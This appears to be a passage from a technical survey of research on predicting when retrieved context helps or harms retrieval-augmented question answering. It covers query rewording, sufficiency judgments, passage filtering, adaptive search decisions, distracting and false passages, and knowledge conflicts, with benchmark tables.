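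The predictors that look at the search results were better at finding versions with good rankings, but this did not improve the answers. With the embedding retriever, NQC had a correlation of 0.33 with nDCG@5 and −0.04 with coverage.

These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations between word rarity and retrieval gain, because much of the variation in gain across different questions comes from the reader's existing knowledge, which word rarity hardly reflects. Across the 31 versions of one question, the reader's knowledge and the facts needed are the same. Only the search results differ, and specific words tend to improve those. The study has no closed-book condition, so it can't show whether any version's context was better than none.

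Much of the improvement came from rewording itself rather than from the predictor's choice of version. With BM25, always using the best single method accounts for 0.098 of the 0.125 rise in coverage. This policy would also be simpler, since the system would not have to generate and score the other versions. Arabzadeh and colleagues report that selection consistently beat it, and the best predictors did so by 0.027 with BM25 and 0.020 with embeddings. These differences close 19% and 15% of the remaining gap to the oracle for coverage.

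These results are weak evidence for selection. Only 6 of the 12 pre-retrieval predictors beat the best single method with BM25, and only 7 did with embeddings, where even the best post-retrieval predictor did worse than the best single method. A developer would have to know in advance which predictor to trust. With 56 information needs, differences of two or three hundredths may also be due to chance. Two of the predictors scored the same or nearly the same as the original question, presumably because they almost always picked it. One of them was a simplified clarity score, whose formula penalises longer queries.

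### Judging whether the context is sufficient

A system could instead read the passages and judge whether they contain enough information to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the context says only "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another sentence says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

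This judgment needs only the question and the passages, so a system can make it before the reader model writes anything. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand and tested how well several models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of them with one example in its prompt, and a cheaper 24-billion-parameter model matched 88%. With only 115 examples, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's accuracy is about 87% to 96%.

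A sufficient context can still mislead. The definition doesn't require the supported answer to be true, because a system in use has no reference answer to compare it with. For example, a passage that states the wrong birthplace for a person is sufficient for a question about where that person was born.

An insufficient context can also be useful. The larger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Often they could answer from their training alone. Sometimes the question needed only a yes or no, or the passages supplied one missing link and the model could fill in the rest. Dropping every insufficient context, or refusing to answer, would lose many of these correct answers.

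Joren and colleagues studied when a system should abstain from answering. Retrieved context made the models they tested less likely to abstain, even though it often lacked the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Accuracy rose overall, but with context the models gave wrong answers to some questions they had previously abstained on. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more or less often.

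Joren and colleagues used a logistic regression to combine the sufficiency judgment with the model's own rating of how likely its answer was to be right. The system withheld its answer if the result fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. At some thresholds, adding the sufficiency judgment to self-rated confidence raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. It did not improve accuracy for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine two to four facts.

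The combined method can make its prediction only after generation, because the confidence rating requires an answer. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question to compute the rating. Abstaining protects the user from a wrong answer, but unlike selective retrieval, it can't recover the right answer that the reader model might have given without the passages.

### Filtering single passages

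Dropping the whole context discards good passages along with bad ones. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, decide passage by passage instead. They define a passage's contribution as the loss of quality when it alone is removed:

contribution(c) = v(all passages) − v(all passages except c)

Here v is the log-probability the reader assigns to the right answer. Suppose it is −0.5 with five passages in the prompt. Removing only passage A lowers it to −2.0, so A contributes +1.5. Removing only passage B raises it to −0.2, so B contributes −0.3. The filter keeps every passage with a positive contribution, so it would keep A and drop B.

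Computing true contributions requires the right answer and an extra run of the reader for each passage, so Deng and colleagues trained a small model to predict the contributions from the question and the passages. It processes each passage with the question, then compares the passages with one another so it can account for overlap. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation above 0.75 with the true contributions on all eight tasks.

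The table shows results on six of the tasks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with passages from an E5 retriever. Scores are percentages, and the metric varies by task. The filter that uses true contributions serves as the oracle.

| Task | Closed-book | All passages | Predicted filter | Filter with true contributions | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 20.6 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 63% |
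| TriviaQA | 52.9 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 75% |
| HotpotQA | 24.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 90% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining facts) | 23.5 | 24.4 | 26.0 | 30.7 | 25% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 71.5 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 16% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30.1 | 27.1 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 78% |

On TruthfulQA, the model was less accurate with retrieved context than without it, and the filter removed enough bad context to make it slightly more accurate than closed-book. The gains on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA are much larger than those of Dado and colleagues' pre-generation selectors on the same three question sets with E5. The comparison is loose because the E5 version, the measures and the oracles all differ, but it fits the idea that removing a bad passage helps more than choosing between all the passages and none.

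The filter with true contributions isn't an upper bound on performance, because it scores each passage separately. If two passages both contain the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a contribution of zero and the filter drops both. Deng and colleagues remove duplicate passages beforehand, but two differently worded passages can still state the same fact. On TruthfulQA with a Qwen model as the reader, the filter with predicted contributions scored slightly higher than the one with true contributions (28.8 against 28.6).

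The filter also saves time, since the reader has less to process. With 50 passages per question on Natural Questions, filtering and answering took 481 milliseconds, compared with 811 for answering from all the passages. Most of the extra computation is in training, where each example with ten passages needs about 11 runs of the reader. Deng and colleagues say that the model also still has to be optimised separately for each task.

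Predicting only how many passages a question needs takes less computation. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a classifier to estimate from the question alone whether it combines two, three or four facts, and retrieved that many passages. On MuSiQue this did worse than always retrieving five. Even retrieving the correct number every time gave an F1 of 0.200, compared with 0.221 for a fixed five. The needed passages are often not the top-ranked ones, so a system that retrieves only two will miss any ranked third.

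Results improved when a 12-billion-parameter language model picked the predicted number of passages from a larger set. With the best retriever, F1 on MuSiQue rose from 0.260 with a fixed five passages to 0.283. When the same model also decided how many passages to pick, F1 fell to 0.212. Knowing how much evidence a question needs helped only when combined with a judgment about which passages supplied it.

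### Deciding when to search

The experiments above, apart from the rewording study, assume that the system has already searched. Skipping the search saves more, and researchers were building systems that could do so before they began to predict gain as a number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two early approaches. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues used the popularity of a question's subject as a simple trigger for searching. In 2024, Jeong and colleagues' Adaptive-RAG used a trained classifier to judge a question's complexity, which determined whether the system skipped the search, searched once or searched repeatedly. In Self-RAG (2023), Asai and colleagues trained the reader itself to write special tokens that request a search and assess the retrieved passages.

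*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and BM25 on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were published systems, and 27 were general measures of a model's uncertainty. One measure computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each token of its closed-book answer and triggers a search if the highest value is large. DRAGIN, one of the published systems, checks for uncertain tokens while the model generates its answer and searches whenever it finds one.

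Each cell gives the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, then the average number of calls to the model and to the retriever per question. 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require combining facts from several documents.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never search | 44.6 (1.0, 0) | 63.6 (1.0, 0) | 31.8 (1.0, 0) |
| Always search once | 49.6 (1.0, 1.0) | 61.0 (1.0, 1.0) | 37.4 (1.0, 1.0) |
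| Adaptive-RAG, from the question | 49.6 (2.0, 0.98) | 62.8 (1.5, 0.54) | 45.4 (5.2, 2.64) |
| DRAGIN, while writing | 48.0 (4.5, 2.24) | 66.6 (4.1, 2.06) | 45.6 (5.8, 2.92) |
| Highest entropy in the closed-book answer | 50.6 (1.7, 0.73) | 65.0 (1.2, 0.22) | 37.6 (2.0, 0.95) |

The entropy threshold did about as well as the published systems or better on the two sets of single-fact questions, with far fewer calls. On TriviaQA it searched for only 22% of questions. With 500 questions, though, a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures perform comparably on questions that combine facts, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA the systems that can search repeatedly were about eight points ahead. Selection doesn't explain that lead, because a method with no predictor, which kept searching until the model produced an answer, also scored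 45.4%.

An entropy threshold needs a finished closed-book answer for every question, so it is a post-generation predictor. Measures that compare several answers take more compute. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), they need one call to the reader for each sampled answer, plus further calls to another model if they group answers by meaning. The paper's own method instead runs a small BERT-sized model once per passage to predict how useful the passage will be.

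Dong and colleagues argue that always reading five passages is too weak a baseline. Without a predictor, a developer could also have the reader use fewer passages for every question, or use passages for only a random share of questions. They compared a threshold on the reader's closed-book confidence with the best of these simple policies, under the same cap on the average number of passages per question.

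At a cap of half a passage, which leaves some questions without any, the threshold was more accurate in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. At a cap of two passages, the results depended on how often context spoils answers. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, where spoiled answers are common, the threshold gained 5.1 points, 30% of what an oracle could gain under the same cap. On the question sets with small pools of passages, the threshold gained at most 1.1 points, and reading two or three passages for every question was as good or better.

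They then counted the time spent writing closed-book answers against the threshold and allowed the simple policies the same time. The threshold lost in all three small-pool settings and in one of the four Wikipedia settings. In the other three Wikipedia settings, at a cap of two passages, it kept gains of 4.4, 3.2 and 1.0 points. The 3.2-point gain, for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, depends on a lenient grader that accepts any answer containing the right one.

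The model's confidence helped predict whether to search, but not how many passages to read. Dong and colleagues looked at questions where adding one passage either corrected a wrong answer or made a right answer wrong. When they compared one question of each kind, the model had been less confident on the corrected one 63% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they increased the number of passages from one to five, this happened 44% to 58% of the time.

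On Wikipedia, the retriever's similarity scores separated repaired from spoiled answers about as well as confidence did, at 71% to 76%. That is better than the weak correlations between retrieval scores and gain would suggest. One likely reason is that the test leaves out questions whose result stayed the same, while a correlation also penalises a predictor for failing to recognise them. The scores require a search but no closed-book answer, so a rule based on them would be faster. Dong and colleagues' selection rules used only confidence, so they don't show how well such a rule would choose.

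Choosing a policy also takes graded data. Dong and colleagues simulated a developer who grades 400 questions and picks the fastest policy whose accuracy is within one point of the best fixed policy. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the chosen policy was more than one point worse than the best fixed policy in 56% of the simulations. A more cautious rule that allows for sampling error cut this to 10%.

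Current agents decide for themselves whether to search, often several times per question. *HiPRAG* (2025) distinguishes over-search, where the agent runs searches it doesn't need, from under-search, where it fails to look up something it doesn't know. Training can encourage over-search. *SAAS* (2026) describes an agent rewarded only for correct final answers. Searching often helped with hard questions and unnecessary searches weren't penalized, so the agent relied on search more and more. By the end of training, about 50% of its search steps were redundant.

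Extra searches can also lower accuracy. *AutoSearch* (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model run a fixed number of searches per question. On Natural Questions, one search gave close to the best accuracy. On Bamboogle, whose questions need several steps, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. The right number depends on the question, which favours letting the agent decide, but the agent must also recognise when to stop.

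The cost of these decisions is harder to estimate than the cost of a single search. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) notes that the cost of an agent's retrieval includes reasoning steps and tokens, which vary with the question and the agent's behaviour. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends agents when nobody can specify the search path in advance, and suggests that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simpler queries. It also recommends evaluating agents on search cost, delay and stopping behaviour as well as final answers.

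## Controlled experiments: giving models context chosen to mislead

In the studies so far, a retriever chose the context, mostly from Wikipedia. The questions varied in difficulty and in how well the reader knew the subject, so worse answers could have had causes other than the passages. A controlled experiment keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The passage may support the right answer, cover an unrelated subject, resemble the question without answering it, or state something false. Comparing the answer given with each passage to the closed-book answer shows how much that kind of passage changed the answer.

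Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give a small example of the design with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The table shows how much each text, placed before the sentence, changed the score of "Berlin":

| Kind of context | Text | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
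| Supports the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Same relation, another subject | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Unrelated, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Unrelated, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| False | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If the score of "Berlin" changes by −2.3 and another word's score stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that word fall to a tenth of what they were. In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" nearly as much as the false sentence does. The sentence about France raises it, probably because it shows the model what kind of completion to write.

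Experiments like this can't measure how often a retriever would return each kind of text. A false passage that turns three quarters of a reader's right answers wrong does little harm overall if the retriever returns it for one question in a thousand, but a lot if it returns it for one in five.

### Passages that resemble the question

A distracting passage resembles the question but doesn't answer it, and it lowers the quality of the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage distracts a reader before the reader writes anything. They gave the reader a question and one passage, with an instruction to answer from the passage or to output a fixed abstention phrase if the passage lacked the answer. They then took the probability that the reader assigned to abstaining:

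distracting effect = 1 − P(abstain | question, passage)

They computed this score only for passages without the answer, so a reader that recognised every such passage would always score near 0. A score of 0.97 means the reader is almost certain to answer anyway.

One question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). For this question, a language model wrote a distracting passage that mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a popular misconception. The passage scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for three readers with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for three with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for one with 70 billion. One of the smallest readers still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when it was given a passage with the right answer followed by this one.

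Amiraz and colleagues found that the order of passages from most to least distracting is very similar for different readers, and argue that how distracting a passage is depends mostly on the passage. The film example shows the limit of this argument. The same passage can be the most distracting of several for two readers, even though one ignores it and the other follows it. A system deciding whether to include a passage needs to estimate how strongly it would distract the system's own reader.

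To check that the score matters for answers, they put a distracting passage in the prompt beside one that contained the right answer. They called a passage weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. These are the percentages of Natural Questions that each reader answered correctly:

| Reader | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
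| Llama, 3 billion | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Falcon, 3 billion | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |

Hard distractors lowered scores by 6 to 11 points, compared with 0.5 to 5 for weak ones. A measurement that takes one pass through the reader per passage, without generating any text, therefore separated more harmful passages from less harmful ones.

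The score is still far from predicting retrieval gain. A passage that answers the question also makes the reader unlikely to abstain, so good passages and hard distractors would both score high. Amiraz and colleagues avoided this by using the reference answers to remove every passage that contained or implied the right answer, which a deployed system can't do. The score shows that the reader will use a passage, but judging whether it should requires a separate check, such as a sufficiency judgement. The experiment also has no closed-book condition, so it doesn't show when the reader would have done better without the passage.

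#### Why retrievers rank distracting passages highly

Amiraz and colleagues also scored how distracting the passages from an ordinary search are. They searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with an embedding retriever and excluded the passages that answered the question. Among the rest, those ranked higher were more distracting on average, and adding a neural reranker made the top five more distracting still. They attribute this to a selection effect, because a passage without the answer ranks high only if it has features that the search system mistakes for relevance, and those features can mislead the language model too.

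Their invented passages suggest that a passage distracts mainly by supplying something that could serve as the answer. The least distracting kind only covered a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own birth date. The most distracting kind offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer that it was uncertain. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found a similar pattern after appending one misleading sentence to medical questions. A sentence stating a wrong answer steered the models more than a sentence giving evidence for that answer.

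Retrieval scores barely distinguish passages that support an answer from passages on the same question that don't. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested how well several measures separate supporting passages from unhelpful ones. They used AUC, the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen supporting passage above a randomly chosen unhelpful one, where 0.5 is chance. When the unhelpful passages came from searches on other subjects, BM25 and embedding similarity both scored close to 1. When the unhelpful passages were about the same question but contained no answer, both fell to chance. Measuring how much the reader model's response depended on each passage still worked, but that requires a finished response. These results help explain why predictors built on retrieval scores correlated so weakly with gain in the Technion and Glasgow studies,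 where the predictors compared sets of passages that were nearly all on the right subject.

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured how often search returns hard distractors, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader. With embedding retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Far fewer than 60% of answers were wrong, because the right passage was usually there too. Stronger retrievers returned more distracting passages, but they also found more answers, and accuracy rose overall. With five passages in the prompt, the Qwen model answered 51% of questions correctly using BM25 and 68% using embeddings.

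### Position and length

In the experiments on pointwise mutual information, models used a document best when it came first or last in the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues found that distracting passages also have the most influence in those positions. When they put one correct passage among weak distractors, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the correct passage was. Replacing a weak distractor in the middle with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and replacing the last one lowered it by about 7.

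With ordinary search results, the effect of position nearly disappeared. They tried five ways of ordering the top five passages, including orders designed to put the likely best passage in the most favoured slot or to keep likely distractors out of it. None differed significantly from a random order. They suggest this is because search puts useful and distracting passages near the top together, so any slot that helps one also helps the other. Reordering helped more in the mutual-information experiments, where exactly one document held the answer. A program knows each passage's position before generation without extra computation, but to use that information it must already be able to tell a good passage from a distracting one.

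Length, likewise, matters less than what fills it. In *The Power of Noise*, an earlier experiment (*The Power of Noise*, 2024), adding ten random Wikipedia documents to five BM25 passages raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 22% to 29%. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated length from similarity using newer models and whole documents. They took 270 questions, each with a source document that answers it, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. Some were on the same topic as the source, and others were random documents of similar length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

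| Documents added to the source | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two on the same topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four on the same topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random documents did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016 with both sizes pooled). The other two models showed no consistent difference. Random documents barely affected gpt-5-mini and lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points for any of the three models.

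#### How unrelated text interferes

Kukreja and colleagues examined how unrelated text lowers the score of the right answer in five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. After the sentence about computers, the model still had its information about Germany. The score fell later, in a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the last position in the prompt, these heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the unrelated sentence. They raised the scores of words connected with computers and contributed less of the information from the question that supported "Berlin".

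The researchers then prevented about ten of these heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context. Across two arithmetic tasks, HotpotQA, and a set of biomedical questions, this restored 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text and mostly preserved the benefit of useful context. Blocking 20 heads restored only about 30%, because some of the additional heads also read useful evidence.

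The shift in attention happens before the first word of the answer, so in principle a program could use it as a warning. Kukreja and colleagues used it only for repair and did not test whether it predicts which answers will go wrong. They used questions whose right answers they knew to identify the attention heads, and the repair doesn't determine whether a passage is relevant. Dado and colleagues' Internal Prober may pick up similar changes.

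### True statements about the wrong case, and false statements

A passage can mislead by being true of something else. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared this kind of error with plain falsehood. Suppose a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The researchers would prepare three statements:

- a correct statement of the 2015 wage
- an out-of-scope statement, which correctly gives the wage for January 1, 2016
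- a false statement, which gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015

The last two statements support the same wrong answer, so any difference in their effect comes from how they support it. The set has 959 such questions, and the mismatches involve dates, places, or people and things that share a name. Each question has five options, one of which is "Insufficient information". Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question with no context, with each statement alone, and with the correct statement paired with a misleading one, in both orders.

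The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly both without context and with the correct statement, and averages over the six models:

| Context | Right answer | Wrong answer that the context supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope statement | 56.9% | 29.2% |
| False statement | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct statements | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| False and correct statements | 77.1% | 21.0% |

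In the formula for expected gain, these are rates at which context makes the model lose right answers. The out-of-scope statement alone made it lose 43% of its right answers, counting switches to "Insufficient information", and the false statement made it lose 82%. The rate was about 24% in Dong and colleagues' test with ordinary Wikipedia passages.

These rates probably overstate the effect on answers that the models really knew, because a model that guesses among the four substantive options is right a quarter of the time. In a check on 200 questions with the options reordered, only 62% of the answers that were right in the original order were right in all three orders. On those questions, the out-of-scope statement led to the wrong answer 18% of the time and the false statement 58% of the time. One model, OLMo, also raises the average for out-of-scope statements, because its rate on the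 full set is 73%, compared with 16% to 26% for the other five models.

When the two statements contradicted each other, the models chose the false statement's answer on 38.1% of questions if that statement came first, but on only 3.9% if the correct one did. The prompt placed the question before the statements, so the first statement was closer to the question. In Cuconasu and colleagues' prompts the question came last, and a hard distractor did the most damage in the last position, next to the question. Closeness to the question would explain both results, although neither study isolates its effect. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier.

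#### Could a check before generation catch these statements?

In a separate request, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each statement applied to the question, regardless of its truth. The models recognised only 62% of the out-of-scope statements as inapplicable, even though each named its date, place or subject. They judged all the correct statements and 96% of the false ones to be applicable.

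A filter based on this judgement would remove most out-of-scope statements and keep the useful ones, but it would admit almost every false one. It could still do better than leaving every statement in the prompt and relying on the model to ignore the bad ones. Even after judging an out-of-scope statement inapplicable, models gave the answer it supported on 20% of questions. Removing the statement from the prompt would prevent those errors.

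Retrieval scores would help little with either kind, since changing one figure, date or place barely affects how well a passage matches the question.

### When context contradicts what the model knows

When the context contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can follow either one. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), research from 2021 found that models often kept to memorised facts in such cases. Later work linked the choice to how prominent the subject was in the training data and how confidently the context was worded.

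Recent models follow the context much more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed contradictory context 94.6% of the time even on facts it was highly certain about. Google's Gemini also tended to follow the context by default, but did so only 11.8% of the time when the prompt directed it to its own knowledge.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, which tests whether models resist misleading evidence in the prompt. Its main score appears to be, among answers that match either reality or the false context, the share that match reality. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 55%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 14%. In tests of Qwen3 base models, most of the misleading effect came from worked examples in the prompt, which demonstrate the wrong answer more directly than a retrieved passage usually would. The scores are therefore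 a poor estimate of how often retrieved passages mislead models in RAG, but they show that these models don't reliably reject false context.

Following the context is often right. A model whose training ended last year should accept a new document about this year's election.

A program can detect the disagreement before generation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a "coherent persuasion score" that estimates how far competing context shifts the meaning of a model's likely answers. Yang and colleagues found signs of conflict in models' internal states when passages contradicted one another, even though the models resolved those conflicts poorly. But as the theory of token-level blending implies, the size of the shift can't be used to tell whether the model or the document is right.

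Models know famous subjects better, so a document that contradicts a model's confident answer is more likely to be wrong if it concerns a famous subject than if it concerns an obscure subject or a recent event. A predictor could combine the size of the shift with the fame of the subject and the date of the document, but none of these experiments tests such a combination.

Internal signals may also be unstable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a study in which attention heads that promote either the context's answer or the memorised one could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. A predictor trained on one kind of contradiction might therefore fail on another.

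### Instructions that bind the model to the context

RAG prompts commonly instruct the model to answer only from the documents. *In RAG We Trust?* shows that this can stop a model from answering questions it could answer alone. The paper's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused every question when the passages were off-topic, answered 77.6% of questions correctly when given three unaltered passages per question, retrieved from a collection of fact-checking evidence. That was about six points lower than with no context and no such instruction, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the test had only 37 distinct questions. The refusals are much clearer evidence that the instruction can hurt, and the questions that the model could answer alone but not with search results were ones where the retriever had failed to find relevant passages.

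An instruction like this makes the reader follow the context almost completely, so f in the earlier formula E[gain] = f × (s − k) is close to 1. The average gain is then roughly the share of questions whose context supports the answer minus the share that the reader already knows.

A strict instruction to follow the context gives a developer much more reason to check whether the passages are sufficient. In the earlier invented example, a perfect detector of support had a correlation of 0.475 with gain. If the reader followed the context completely, that correlation would rise to 0.70. Using the context only when it supports the answer, and otherwise dropping both the context and the instruction, would give 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for always using the context. With the more flexible reader, the same detector added only two percentage points.

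The main experiment altered facts in the passages between retrieval and the prompt. The researcher, Fasolino, took the questions that the model had answered correctly with clean passages and measured how many it then failed:

| Altered passages, out of three | Right answers lost | Answers that repeated altered content | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
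| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Many of the lost answers were refusals, and the model repeated the altered content less often than the first column might suggest. The intervals are wide, such as 25% to 48% for a single altered passage. The passages were altered after retrieval and kept their original scores, so no predictor based on scores could have detected the changes. A predictor that reads the passages might notice one altered passage contradicting two others, but it would have much less evidence if all three had changed.

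Wang and colleagues tested a more careful instruction, which told models to use only context that applied to the question and to abstain if such context was missing or contradictory. With the out-of-scope statement alone, the wrong answers it was meant to induce fell from 29% to 15%, but abstentions rose from 12% to 78% and right answers fell from 57% to 7%. Even with the correct statement alone, accuracy dropped from 98.7% to 91.3%. The instruction prevents some errors but also keeps the model from using most of its own knowledge, so it may suit a legal search tool better than a general assistant.

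The instruction is the same for every question, so it can't help predict which answers will go wrong. But it changes the consequences of a bad search, so researchers who measure gain under one instruction can't assume that their predictor will work under another.

### How well the reader tolerates noise

Models also differ in how they handle a mixture of useful and useless passages. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with different numbers of passages on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and a biomedical dataset. Answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's FLAN models generally improved as passages were added, then levelled off, usually at ten or more. Answers from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku were best with fewer than five passages and got worse with more. Claude Haiku consistently did worse with context than without it.

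On Natural Questions, the decline occurred even when the retrieved passages included one that annotators had marked as answering the question. In these cases, Claude Haiku and the Llama 2 models scored below their closed-book results with five passages or fewer, and the Llama 3 models did so with ten. A predictor that only detects whether the answer is present would have predicted that context would help in all these cases.

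Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) conclude in the ICML version of *RAGGED* that whether a RAG system stays reliable as it retrieves more text depends mainly on the reader model's robustness to noise. Changing the retriever, reranker or prompt affected performance but did not fundamentally change which pattern a reader followed as the amount of retrieved text grew.

A developer can measure this robustness in advance by running a set of graded questions with different numbers of passages. The result helps the developer choose a reader and a number of passages to use by default for every question. It doesn't distinguish one question from another, as a predictor of gain must.

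Training can also make a model more robust to misleading context. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 questions, using the most distracting passages they could find or write, and tested it on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data. When no passage contained the answer, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%, compared with 56.8% after training on ordinary search results. When a passage did contain the answer, accuracy stayed at about 87%. Before fine-tuning, the model presumably knew many of the answers it got wrong but gave them up when the passages didn't contain them. A predictor fitted to the model before fine-tuning would therefore leave out passages that the fine-tuned model could safely use.

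### Small readers and newer models

Models seem to have become less susceptible to distracting passages. The hard distractors of Amiraz and colleagues lowered scores by about 11 points for 3-billion-parameter readers and 6 for a 70-billion-parameter reader. In MUDDLE, adding whole documents on the same topic lowered newer commercial models' scores by 1 to 6 points compared with the source alone. The comparison is loose because Amiraz and colleagues chose passages for how much they distract a reader, while Luo and colleagues chose theirs by topic. Both experiments supplied the right passage, so they don't measure how often, when search finds nothing useful, a strong model abandons a correct answer it would have given without retrieval.

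False context, however, misled larger Qwen3 models more often. In MISLEADQA, the false statement alone misled three Qwen3 models, ranging from 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 64%, 71% and 85% of the questions each had answered correctly, from the smallest model to the largest. *When Context Misleads* also found that resistance generally declined with size among Qwen3 base models, even as they became better at learning from examples in the prompt. The ability that helps a model use its context may also make it follow false context. In the medical experiment, misleading context frequently steered GPT-5.4 and a 120-billion-parameter open model to the wrong option, as it did a 14-billion-parameter one.

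For a stronger model, then, the main danger may shift from passages that are merely similar to the question to passages that are wrong or out of date. A stronger model also has less to gain from an average search, as in Dong and colleagues' tests. *RAG in the Wild*, by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, likewise found that retrieval from a large and varied collection of sources mainly helped smaller models.

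None of these experiments cleanly compares generations of models on the same questions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions but did not test either model as a reader, and they turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. A model that reasons before answering might detect that a wage belongs to the wrong year. It would have more difficulty detecting a plausible false figure for the right year, unless it had memorized the true figure or could look it up elsewhere.

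## False documents in health search and deployed assistants

The experiments with constructed text don't show how often a real search returns false text, or what else it returns alongside it. Some of the best data on this comes from health search, where human assessors have marked which web pages give wrong medical advice. For news, auditors have asked web-searching commercial chatbots about known falsehoods.

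### Which pages count as harmful

In *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada tested whether a system can tell from the query alone that a search will return harmful pages. They define a harmful page as one that is on-topic but contains incorrect or misleading information.

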